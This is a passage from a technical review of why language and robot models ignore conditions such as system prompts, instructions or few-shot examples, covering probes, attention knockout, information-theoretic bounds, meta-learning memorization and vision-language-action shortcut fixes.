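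Across versions of Llama, pair accuracy correlated strongly (0.908) with how far apart the two instructions pushed the value along u. Models that did badly gave similar values under both instructions. So the ordinary instruct model seems to have a working switch that the written instruction often fails to set, which makes it more like tutor A than tutor B. The evidence covers a choice between two sources. The method worked better when the model could copy its answer from the text than when it had to reason from the text.

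### How models represent competing instructions

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied conflicts between a system prompt and a user's message. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible demands, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain English, and tested eight models with each demand in both positions. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts, so they looked inside it for any sign of the instruction it had not followed.

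They trained probes to tell from a model's activations which side it followed. The best probe for Llama used the last token of the prompt. The best one for gpt-oss-20b used the first token of the reply, and the best one for Qwen2.5-7B used the last token of the reply, when the reply was already written. They compared each probe with a classifier given only which demands were in conflict, which side made each and how the prompts were worded, because some demands win more often than others. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes, where chance is 0.5.

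| Model | Probe | Prompt features alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The Llama probe fell to chance when the labels were shuffled, so the activations contain information about the outcome beyond those features. But there may be no general signal for which side wins, because in the other two models, probes trained on one category of demand averaged only 0.50 and 0.56 on other categories.

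These probes identify which instruction wins, but they don't show that the model still represents the losing one. An intervention gives better evidence. Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted a probe to each of four conflicts, averaged the four directions and added the result to Llama's activations at layer 12. Obedience to the system prompt rose from 13.2% to 53.0% of well-formed replies. For two conflicts (bulleted or numbered lists, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings"), obedience rose whichever option the system prompt demanded. The added vector was the same each time, so the model must have taken the demand from the prompt, as tutor B could.

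The other two conflicts are less clear. The vector made the model write plain English when the system prompt asked for it, but almost never made it write JSON when the system prompt asked for that. The conflict over verb tense was just as lopsided. The vector may partly have pushed the model towards a particular format instead of making it follow the system prompt. The evidence from interventions also comes from only one model and four conflicts.

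The direction that best separated the outcomes worked poorly for changing them, raising obedience only to 15.6%. Another setting seemed to reach 27.6%, but the researchers checked the replies and found that 98.3% were repetition loops.

### Blocking attention

To update a token, attention gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so no information can pass directly between those two tokens in that layer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses this technique, called attention knockout, to trace how models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". Blocking the last token from attending to the subject in several neighbouring middle-to-upper layers at once cut the probability of the right answer by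 up to 60%.

One way to test the tutor is to block attention from the reply to the instruction. If nothing changes, the model may still be using the instruction, because the question's tokens may already have picked up information from it and passed that on to the reply.

*Instruction Anchor* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) demonstrated such a detour in models that take both images and text. The image and the text supported different answers, and an instruction specified which source to use. Blocking the output from attending to that source made almost no difference, but blocking the instruction's tokens from attending to the source, or the output from attending to the instruction, did much more damage. In *What's in the Image?* (2024), a model that could not attend to the image while writing its reply still had an F1 score of 0.4, but it failed completely when the question's tokens could not attend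 to the image.

A tester should begin by blocking attention from every later token to the condition in every layer, then narrow the block to find the route the condition's information takes. Blocking shifts attention onto other tokens, which could itself change the output. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) controls for this by also blocking a span that should not matter, and *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) by blocking other kinds of connection in the same layers. The method is hard to apply to models without attention, such as Mamba (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, 2024).

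Zhang and colleagues also examined the cases where the model used the wrong source. Attention still shifted the balance towards the source named in the instruction, but the competing answer prevailed in the later layers. Amplifying 30 attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, made the model follow the instruction in up to about 60% of these failed cases. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, found a similar result in a robot model, where amplifying the existing instruction signal raised success from 3.8% to 53.0%. Both results fit tutor B.

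### What probes and attention weights leave open

A successful probe shows that information is available, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require.

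Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a probe reads with the features that affect a model's answer. They used a probe that reads whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct will answer "True" or "False", and a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing these shared features flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from a general breakdown.

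Attention weights can mislead in a similar way. Each earlier token supplies a vector v, and the output o of the attention step is the sum of these vectors multiplied by their weights. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write a token's share of the output as

c = α × (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, v)

where α is the attention weight, ‖v‖ and ‖o‖ are the lengths of the vectors, and the cosine measures how closely they point in the same direction. A token with a weight of 0.6 contributes at most 3% if its vector is a twentieth as long as the output. A token with a weight of 0.1 contributes 20% if its vector is twice as long and points the same way. When Cunningham and Cirone removed tokens from four language models, attention weights were the worst of four measures at predicting which ones mattered.

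Models often place a lot of attention on a few tokens that add little to the output. In several of the image models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), such tokens took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied 3% to 16% of the output's size. In Gemma-4, the same attention pattern did affect the output, so the pattern alone doesn't show whether a model uses those tokens. This weakens an argument in *HIPO* (2026), which treats a shift of attention from the user's message to the system prompt as a sign that the system prompt influences the model more strongly.

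### Confirming an internal finding

Each internal finding predicts something about the model's outputs, which a behavioural test can check.

| Internal finding | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A probe at the last token cannot tell which condition the model received | Replacement | Outputs and their probabilities stay the same |
| A probe can read the condition, but the default wins | Conflict, with strong and weak defaults | The condition prevails where the default is weak |
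| Adding a direction makes the model obey the condition | Conflict, with the two demands in both arrangements | The model obeys whichever demand the condition makes, in well-formed replies |
| Blocking attention to the condition changes the output | Removal | Deleting the condition has a similar effect |
| Attention to the condition rose after training | Replacement, before and after training | Swapping the condition now has a larger effect, in the right direction |

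None of these pairings shows that the condition improves the model's performance, which still takes a no-condition comparator.

### What an API user can do

Someone who can use a model only through an API (a service that takes prompts and returns outputs) cannot see its activations. But many APIs return log-probabilities, which can reveal a condition whose effect is too weak to change most replies. Suppose the hint instruction raises the probability that the tutor opens with a question from 0.1% to 5%. Nearly every reply will still be a solution, but the instruction has clearly affected the output probabilities. Without log-probabilities, the tester can sample several hundred replies under each instruction and count how many open with a question.

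*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example of why the probabilities matter. A model always scores one answer 0 and the other either −2 or −1, depending on the information in its prompt. So it always chooses the first answer, but the second answer's score still reveals the information exactly. Karim and colleagues' probe result therefore doesn't show that the right value failed to reach the output scores.

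They also propose two measures that need only log-probabilities. One compares the most probable valid answer with the most probable token that isn't a valid answer, to check whether the model is likely to answer at all. The other compares the right answer with the most probable wrong one. To see what the condition contributes, they replace its content with "REDACTED" and leave the rest of the prompt intact. That word can make a model less likely to commit to an answer, so they suggest trying several kinds of deletion.

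Another test is to change where the condition appears. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 questions right, but it got 399 right when Karim and colleagues restated the correct value at intervals up to the question. A model that recovers like this can use the information, so the obstacle is probably distance or competing text.

If the condition doesn't change the output probabilities at all, the API user cannot distinguish tutor A from a tutor B whose default completely overrides the condition. In *PR-OPD* (2026), probes on many hidden layers could identify which context a model had received, but probes on three summaries of its output probabilities scored only 50% to 52%.

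## Why training can favour a model that ignores the condition

A model learns to use a condition only to the extent that doing so lowers the training loss. In many datasets, using the condition can lower the loss only slightly, even though the condition matters a great deal once the model is in use.

### The most a condition can save

Suppose the loss is the cross-entropy used in CXMI, also called the log loss. Let Y stand for the correct output in the training data, not the model's own output. The best possible model that sees only the main input has an average loss of H(Y|X). The best one that also sees the condition has an average loss of H(Y|X,C). The difference is the conditional mutual information I(Y;C|X), which also equals a difference in uncertainty about the condition:

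I(Y;C|X) = H(C|X) − H(C|X,Y) ≤ H(C|X)

The inequality holds because an entropy cannot be negative. Ignoring the condition therefore raises the loss by at most H(C|X). If the main input nearly determines the condition, ignoring the condition barely raises the loss.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this bound to robots. A frame that shows a drawer usually comes with an instruction to open or close it, so the image leaves little doubt about the instruction. If H(C|X) is at most a small number ε, a model given only images can get within ε of the best loss for a model that is also given instructions.

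The saving can also be small when the condition can't be predicted from the main input. A random session number in a system prompt can't be predicted from the user's question, but the correct reply doesn't depend on it. Knowing the reply therefore doesn't help predict the number, so H(C|X) and H(C|X,Y) are equal and the saving is zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot works in many scenes, each of which allows two tasks. In every scene, people request one task 98% of the time and the other 2%. The usual task differs from scene to scene, and the request determines the correct action.

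A model that follows the request can reach a loss of zero. The best model that ignores it gives the usual task a probability of 0.98, for an average loss of

−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits

If this model always chooses the likelier task, it is right 98% of the time. Now suppose people begin to request the two tasks equally often. The model's probabilities stay as they were, and its average loss becomes

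−0.5 log₂ 0.98 − 0.5 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 2.84 bits

One bit of this loss is unavoidable for any model that ignores the request, because the two tasks are now equally likely to be requested. The other 1.84 bits come from the model's overconfidence in the usual task. Its accuracy falls to 50%.

### The same argument for squared error

Models that output numbers, such as a distance to move or a star rating, often train on squared error instead. The best prediction is then the expected answer, which is E[Y|X,C] with the condition and E[Y|X] without it. The excess loss from ignoring the condition is the variance of the expected answer across conditions, averaged over main inputs:

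excess loss = E[ Var( E[Y|X,C] | X ) ]

Suppose the usual request is to move 10 cm left and the rare one is to move 10 cm right. The variance of the correct movement is p(1−p)d², where d is the distance between the two answers and p is the probability of one of them. This variance is 7.84 cm² when the requests split 98 to 2, and 100 cm² when they split evenly. A model that ignores the request learns from the uneven data to move 9.6 cm left every time. Its mean squared error rises from 7.84 cm² to about 192 cm² when the requests become equally common.

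*When Does Context Help?* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) states a similar theorem for models that predict whether a molecule acts on a protein, where the condition includes the protein's identity. In this version, the benefit of the condition grows with the variance of the data between conditions. But that variance includes differences in which molecules are paired with each condition, and those differences alone create no benefit. If every molecule had the same expected activity under every condition, the formula above would give zero.

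### Why a small saving doesn't settle the matter

The bound limits how much a model can gain from its condition, but it doesn't show that training will produce a model that ignores the condition. In the robot example, the model that follows requests still has a loss 0.14 bits lower than the model that ignores them. A perfect training method with unlimited data would produce the model that follows requests.

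Taken literally, the bound would also cover too many cases. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so in a finite dataset each image occurs with a single instruction, and H(C|X) computed from that dataset is zero. A large enough model could fit every training answer from the images alone, however varied the instructions were. Whether a model ignores the condition depends on how easily it can learn to predict the answer from the main input, compared with how easily it can learn to use the condition.

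The argument therefore also needs the premise that training favours the shortcut. A shortcut is a rule that scores well on the training data without using the information the task was meant to require, as when a robot relies on a visual cue instead of the instruction (*When Listening Becomes Easier*, 2026). Xu and colleagues supply this premise by pointing out that a model that ignores language is simpler. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) explicitly assumes that the shortcut is far easier to optimise than the feature that really determines the answer. It derives from this that the model's internal representation will carry no information about the real feature beyond what the shortcut already gives. The proof relies mainly on this assumption, so the case depends on the evidence for it.

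### Evidence that simple rules win

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the premise into a prediction. They treat learning as compression, in which the total cost is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to encode the N training answers with its help. A learner that minimises this total moves from a simple rule to a more complex one when

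N × (bits saved per example) > extra bits needed to describe the complex rule

Suppose that using the request adds 10,000 bits to the description of the robot's model. At a saving of 0.14 bits per example, it takes about 71,000 examples to offset those bits. If the training requests are split evenly, the saving is 1 bit per example and 10,000 examples are enough.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether each digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour also predicted the answer and was easier to learn than its shape, though usually less reliable. They estimated the description length of each feature from how quickly a network learned it on its own, then predicted how much data a network would need before it relied more on shape than on colour. In a second experiment, they replaced colour with a set of watermarks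 that predicted the answer better than shape but took more memorising. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all variants.

Making the colour less reliable caused the networks to switch to shape earlier. In the watermark experiment, more data eventually led networks to abandon the digit's shape, so adding data did not always help. The theory assumes that a model uses one feature at a time, but the real networks switched gradually. The theory is better evidence for which changes to a dataset will help than for how many examples a real robot needs.

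Other experiments found stronger preferences. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), every feature predicted the answer perfectly, so a second feature added no information about it. The networks relied only on the simplest feature, and scrambling all the others did not change their outputs. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that networks can favour an easily extracted feature even when another feature predicts the answer better, and that deeper networks do this more.

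These results concern features within a single input. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) is closer to the case of a separate condition, because its networks received two inputs. The researchers trained 60 networks on one task and 80 on another, varying the learning rate and the random starting weights. Many of the networks learned to rely on one input and ignore the other.

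### Evidence that early learning matters

A model may also learn to use the main input first and never get much further. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared networks at each stage of training with a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted input values. Write F for the network's prediction, L for the linear classifier's and Y for the correct answer. They measured the part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains as

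I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

Early in training, a linear classifier explained nearly all of the information that the network's predictions gave about the correct labels. In one task with photographs, it explained 80% of the network's success at the point where the network matched its accuracy, while a random classifier of equal accuracy explained 31%. The networks then learned more complex rules while keeping the simple one. Learning simple rules first would therefore delay the use of a condition, but would not by itself prevent it.

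The delay can be long, though, because the first rule removes most of the error from which the model would learn the second. In a minimal version of the robot model, the request is coded as +1 for the usual task and −1 for the rare one. Once this model has learned the 98-to-2 odds, the average gradient on the request's weight under log loss has magnitude 2 × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.04. With evenly split requests it is 0.5, about 13 times as large. Training may well end before the smaller gradient has had much effect.

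*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports experiments on networks that combine several views of a scene. Early periods of training affected how well the networks combined their sources later. The paper concludes that a network's "fate is sealed" early on, so arguments about what it would eventually learn are irrelevant. It also warns against pretraining on one kind of input and adding others afterwards. Marty and colleagues are more optimistic about pretraining, arguing that a model that has already learned a complex feature needs less data to start using it. Both positions extrapolate from experiments on images, and neither settles what happens when developers fine-tune a language model to follow a system prompt.

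### Memorization in meta-learning

Some of the clearest demonstrations come from meta-learning, where a model trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Those examples are the condition. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, models ignored the examples, a failure the researchers named complete memorization.

In Yin and colleagues' main experiment, a model has to predict how far an object has turned from its reference position. Each object has its own reference position, so nobody could give the angle for an unfamiliar object without seeing some examples labelled with theirs. They trained on 50 objects and tested on 15 others, giving the model 15 labelled images as examples for each task. Fifty objects are few enough for a model to recognise each one and remember its reference position. A model that does this doesn't need the examples during training, and it fails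 on the new objects.

They tried two methods. MAML adapts a network to each task by training it for a few more steps on the examples. A conditional neural process (CNP) compresses the examples into a summary and gives it to the network as an extra input. On new objects, with angles on a scale from 0 to 10, the mean squared error was 5.39 for MAML and 8.48 for the CNP. If the angles are evenly spread, always guessing the middle of the scale gives an error of 8.33, so the CNP had apparently learned nothing that applied to new objects.

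Another experiment shows the effect of a redundant condition more directly. The model had to predict points on a wave whose height varied between tasks, and both methods could infer the height from example points. When Yin and colleagues added an input that identified the height, the CNP learned to rely on that input and ignored the examples, even though it could still have inferred the height from them.

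A preference for simplicity alone doesn't explain the object experiment. Yin and colleagues argue that the memorizing model is the more complex one, since its weights have to store what it needs for every training task, yet it reached a lower training error than models that used the examples. Marty and colleagues' rule allows for this, because it favours a more complex solution when the better fit to the training data outweighs the added complexity. Training can therefore favour ignoring a condition because doing so is simpler or because it fits the training data better, and a remedy that only favours simpler models may not work in the second case.

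### Making the examples necessary

One remedy is to make the tasks mutually exclusive, so that no single function can solve them all. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) gives an example in which one task labels dogs 0 and cats 1, and another labels dogs 1 and cats 0. The picture alone no longer determines the label, so the model has to use the examples to work out which task it is doing.

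They generalise this to any random change ε that applies equally to the labels in the examples and to the answer the model must give. If different changes always turn the same answer into different labels, then

H(Y′|X) = H(Y|X) + H(ε)

where Y′ is the changed label. If a coin toss decides which animal gets which label, H(Y|X) rises from 0 to 1 bit, and so does the cost of ignoring the examples. For numerical answers, the same random offset can go on every label in a task.

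On Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, MAML scored 30% when each class always had the same label. Shuffling the labels within the same groups of classes raised the score to 43%, and regrouping the classes as well raised it to 46%. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, MAML reached 98% even with fixed labels when Rajendran and colleagues stopped training early. With fixed labels, a model can ignore the examples without doing worse in training, but this one still learned to use them. Rajendran and colleagues attributed this to sufficient training data.

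*Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (2020) objects that adding random noise to labels increases a model's dependence on the examples only by H(ε), the information in the noise, and adds no information about the tasks. A model could learn to decode the noise without getting better at anything else. However, the 13-point gain from shuffling suggests that the model learns something that carries over to new classes, at least in classification. Shuffling is impossible where labels have a fixed meaning. For example, a developer cannot randomly assign drugs to symptoms to make a prescribing system read medical histories.

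### Penalising what the model remembers

Yin and colleagues proposed a remedy that doesn't change the labels. A model that ignores the examples has to get its answer from the main input and its weights, so they limit how much information it can take from one or the other. Their first version adds noise to the activations computed from the main input and penalises the information that gets through. This sometimes failed, perhaps because a network can compute its answer before the noise is added and pass on only the answer, which takes few bits.

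The second version limits what the weights can store. It treats each weight as a random number with a learned mean and spread, and trains on

loss = prediction loss + β × D_KL(q(θ) ‖ N(0, I))

The last term measures how far the distribution of the weights, q(θ), is from a standard normal distribution, which contains no information about the training tasks. The penalty doesn't apply to the weights that adapt to the examples or process them, so the model can use the examples without increasing the penalty.

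| Test on new tasks | Without penalty | With penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Object rotation, MAML (error) | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| Object rotation, CNP (error) | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| Omniglot, 20 characters, one example each (MAML accuracy) | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 classes, one example each (MAML accuracy) | 26.3% | 43.6% |

The classification tests used fixed labels. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, reduced the CNP's error only to 6.86, so the placement of the penalty matters. If the penalty's strength, β, is too low, the model memorises, and if it is too high, the weights store too little to do the task.

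These experiments also show that high accuracy before adaptation can be a sign that a model is ignoring the examples. On Omniglot, unpenalised MAML had 99.2% accuracy on its training tasks before it adapted to the examples, so the examples could add less than one point. With the penalty, accuracy before adaptation was 5%, which is chance. Low accuracy before adaptation does not rule out the problem, however. With five examples per class on Mini-ImageNet, unpenalised MAML started close to chance but still scored 12 points lower on new tasks than the penalised version.

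Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, found that as memorization set in, the weights MAML produced for different tasks became nearly identical. They add a loss term that pushes these weights apart in proportion to how much the tasks differ, and report accuracy gains of about 36% on Omniglot. The term rewards the difference itself, so a developer still has to check that outputs change in the right direction.

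### Six causes and their signs

A tester who finds an unused condition can look for six causes, several of which may be present at once.

1. **The condition is redundant.** The main input reveals it, as in the robot example. To check, train a classifier to guess the condition from the main input alone. Its log loss on new data is an estimated ceiling on H(C|X), and so on what the condition can save. A model with this problem tends to do well on usual pairings of main input and condition and badly on rare ones.

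2. **The condition is constant.** If it never varies in training, the model gets no evidence about what a change in it should do. Cheng and Zhang's molecule model had an input for the round of experiments, but the training code set it to 0 throughout because the data lacked this information. Supplying the real round in tests changed the average score by −0.002, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing the protein's identity, which did vary in training, with a generic value lowered the score from 0.850 to 0.792. The sign is a count of one, or nearly one, when a developer lists the distinct values of the condition in the training data.

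3. **The answers are already in the weights.** The model has memorised the training cases, or learned the facts in pretraining. It does well on training cases with the condition removed, and badly on new cases that require it. Fine-tuning can also push a language model towards its stored knowledge and away from supplied text, an effect called context-parametric inversion.

4. **The loss charges for using the condition.** Some models with latent variables pay a penalty for each bit that the variable carries, and carrying nothing is the cheapest choice if a bit costs more than it saves. Yin and colleagues' penalty works the other way round, because it falls on the routes that bypass the condition. The sign is a penalty term that drops to nearly zero during training, together with a condition that comes back into use when the developer weakens the penalty.

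5. **The labels are noisy.** Suppose a tutoring model learns from human tutors who gave hints only 30% of the time when told to, and otherwise gave solutions. Using the instruction then saves little, and a perfect imitator would also disobey 70% of the time. Marty and colleagues found a related effect in their watermark experiment, where networks abandoned the digit's shape sooner when it predicted the label less reliably. To find this cause, check a sample of the training outputs against their conditions. A model that obeys about as often as its training data does has learned what it was shown.

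6. **The reward does not depend on the condition.** If a tutor's reward is 1 whenever its reply contains the correct final answer, giving the solution earns full marks whatever the instruction says, and obeying a request for hints earns nothing. More training then makes the problem worse. The sign is easy to test for: score the same reply under two conditions that call for different replies, and see whether the reward changes.

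## Robots that act on the scene and ignore the instruction

A vision-language-action model turns camera images (the main input) and a written instruction (the condition) into robot movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has already learned to answer questions about pictures. This model, called the backbone, processes the images and the instruction. A second network, the action expert, uses the backbone's activations to produce a short sequence of movements. The robot then takes new images and the cycle repeats.

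People usually record training demonstrations for these models by repeating one task many times in one scene. The images then nearly determine the instruction, and Xu and colleagues applied the mutual-information bound to this case. They add that each recording contains many images and movements but only one instruction, so the instructions vary much less than the images and movements do.

In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) measure this redundancy with scene entropy, the uncertainty about the task that remains once the scene is known. For LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, it is 0.88 bits. Nearly all of that comes from LIBERO Goal, one of LIBERO's four parts, where ten tasks share a scene. Goal has a quarter of the tasks, so it contributes ¼ × log₂ 10, or 0.83 bits. In the other three parts, the scene almost always determines the task.

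### Policies trained without instructions

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies (models that choose a robot's actions) with the instruction hidden throughout. These policies serve as a baseline for policies of the same design trained with instructions.

| Test | Success with instructions | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 household tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
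| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 55.2% | near 0% |

The score on LIBERO Goal is about what a policy would get by always doing the same one of the ten tasks.

For SimplerEnv, the policies trained on recordings of real robots and then ran in simulated scenes that looked different. The training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, but the loss without instructions is about 60% higher, so the instructions carried some useful information. Any visual cues the policy without instructions had learned were useless in the new scenes.

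These experiments show that a policy can succeed on most of LIBERO from the images alone, so a policy trained with instructions could learn to ignore the instructions. To find out whether it does, a tester has to change the instruction given to the fully trained model.

### Changing the instruction

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, first removed the instructions given to three models trained on LIBERO. Average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. The models evidently differ in how much they rely on the instruction, though an unfamiliar empty instruction may also have caused part of each drop.

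Their main experiment, LIBERO-CF, is a conflict test. It keeps LIBERO's scenes but gives the model a counterfactual instruction, which asks for a different task that is possible in the scene but that the model has rarely or never practised there.

| Model | Touched the object named | Completed the new task | Completed the old task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
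| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The last column is the evidence for the shortcut, because it shows the robot competently doing something it wasn't asked to do. A low score on the new tasks alone could just mean that the model lacks the skill. When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from some of the scenes and kept the instructions the same, average success on the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%, so the models could do some of these tasks but defaulted to the familiar one.

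The problem also occurs on real robots. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle of three identical cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The model then touched the correct cup in 20% of trials when asked for the left one and 30% when asked for the right one.

In a milder test on different tasks, *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) found that neither asking a robot to pick up a pan "by the handle" nor leaving out every hint about where to hold it made a significant difference to success, which never exceeded 30%. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that changing the instruction did affect such models' computation, and that the new target could be recovered from the activations, yet the robot often went for the original object. This resembles tutor B, whose habit outweighed an instruction it had registered.

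### How LangForce works

LangForce changes the training objective so that a movement earns extra credit if it depends on the instruction. Write v for the images, ℓ for the instruction and a for the movement. The credit is the log-likelihood ratio

log π(a|v,ℓ) − log p(a|v) = log p(ℓ|a,v) − log p(ℓ|v)

The left side compares the movement's probability with and without the instruction. If the images alone give "open the drawer" a probability of 0.5 and the instruction raises it to 1, the log ratio is 1 bit. If the images alone give it 0.98 and the instruction again raises it to 1, the log ratio is only 0.03 bits. The right side equals the left and measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction after seeing the movement.

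Training needs estimates with and without the instruction, and LangForce gets both from one backbone.

1. It adds 64 learned tokens, called latent action queries, to the backbone's input. The action expert receives the backbone's activations at these tokens and nothing else.
2. In the vision-only branch, the order is images, queries, instruction. Each token can draw only on tokens before it, so the queries contain no information from the instruction. The action expert learns to predict the demonstrated movement from them, but this loss does not update the backbone, which therefore can't learn the shortcut from it.
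3. In the full branch, the order is images, instruction, queries. The queries can now draw on both inputs, and the action expert again learns to predict the movement.
4. The total loss is 0.7 times the full branch's loss, plus 0.3 times the vision-only branch's loss, minus 0.1 times the estimated ratio.
5. When the robot is working, only the full branch runs, so the method adds no cost at that stage.

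To compute the ratio in step 4, LangForce takes the log-probability the backbone assigns to the instruction's words given the images and the queries, and subtracts the log-probability it assigns them given the images alone. Training treats the second term as fixed, because otherwise the model could raise the ratio by getting worse at predicting instructions from images.

The formula doesn't fully explain why the method works, because this implementation differs from the derivation. The queries in the ratio come from the vision-only branch, so they can't contain anything about the instruction that the images lack. The term may still help by keeping the backbone's language ability in use, and Lian and colleagues do find that their model can still hold a conversation after robot training, while the ordinary version produces gibberish.

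On SimplerEnv, average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the queries without the two-branch objective gave 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the objective. The full method's score appears as 63.5% in one passage of the paper, which would make the objective's share 6 points instead of 9. SimplerEnv counts completed tasks under the usual instructions, so the gain is only indirect evidence that the model follows them better. A trial with a real robot tests this more directly, because four vegetables shared a scene and the robot had to pick up the one named in the instruction. Successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120.

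Guo and colleagues found no such benefit when they trained on 16 tasks that shared a scene. They scored intent, meaning whether the robot attempted the right action on the right object, separately from success. On familiar layouts, LangForce scored 65.1% and the same design without it scored 67.9%. When objects swapped places, both scored 6.3%.

### Task scrubbing and action-expert pretraining

Task scrubbing, the method in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, makes the task harder to infer from the images. During training, a small classifier learns to predict the task from the model's visual features. The classifier is updated normally, but its gradient reaches the visual part of the model with the sign reversed, so the visual features keep changing in ways that make the classifier fail. The instruction then indicates the task more consistently than the visual features do.

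Each of two tasks had its own camera angle in training, and the test paired each instruction with the other task's angle. Ordinary π0 did the task that matched the camera angle in 99% of these trials and the requested task in none. After scrubbing, it completed the requested task 48% of the time and never did the one that matched the angle, while success on the usual pairings barely changed (70% before, 69% after). π0.5 improved less, completing the requested task 28% of the time, up from 0%. The model from one of its three training runs still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time, and success on the usual pairings fell from 66% to 45%.

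The data alone don't determine whether a model takes the shortcut. SmolVLA, a smaller model trained on the same two tasks, never followed the camera angle even without scrubbing, although it completed only 10% of the crossed tasks. Penalising attention to the images worked much less well than scrubbing, and π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of trials. Scrubbing needs a task label for every demonstration, and its strength must be tuned for each model. The researchers tuned it partly by checking success on crossed pairings, and they tested scrubbing only on pairs of tasks.

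In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead trace the problem to the action expert's random starting weights. The backbone already has a good grasp of language, but they argue that an untrained action expert quickly settles on visual shortcuts and that its gradients then damage the backbone's language ability. Their remedy, action-expert pretraining, has two stages. They first train the action expert on images and movements without instructions, keeping the backbone fixed. Then they add new layers to the action expert, include the instructions, and train everything together. Learned gates control how strongly the backbone's features enter each layer, which helps preserve the movement skills from the first stage.

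Training a vision-only policy first is meant to fix the vision-only shortcut, because the action expert no longer has to learn how to move and what the instruction means at the same time. In a simulated picking task with random layouts, the two-stage version succeeded with unseen objects 84% of the time, compared with 56% for the same design trained in one stage.

Xu and colleagues also compared their method with LangForce on the LIBERO-PRO benchmark. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes LIBERO scores above 90% largely to memorisation. One of the benchmark's tests requests a different object in a familiar scene, and another keeps the instruction but swaps objects' positions. The comparison uses scores averaged over LIBERO's four parts.

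| Model | Different object requested | Objects moved |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1% | 21% |
| LangForce | 21% | 7% |
| Action-expert pretraining, backbone also trained | 28% | 27% |

LangForce got better at new requests but worse at finding moved objects. Xu and colleagues suggest that it relies so heavily on the instruction that it neglects the images, and that pretraining avoids this trade-off. Later results from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, cast doubt on the claim about pretraining. In the same kinds of test on three of the four parts, pretraining scored 30.9% on new requests and 18.8% on moved objects, while π0.5 scored 29.6% and 31.7%. The two studies' results differ most for π0.5 on new requests. The way the benchmark passes instructions to the model may explain the difference. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) corrected this before running their own tests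 in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*.

Of these methods, scrubbing has the most direct evidence that it makes a robot follow an instruction when a visual cue conflicts with it, but that evidence comes from the narrowest setting. Pretraining has been tested more broadly, with mixed results when objects were moved.

### When the instruction retrieves a remembered place

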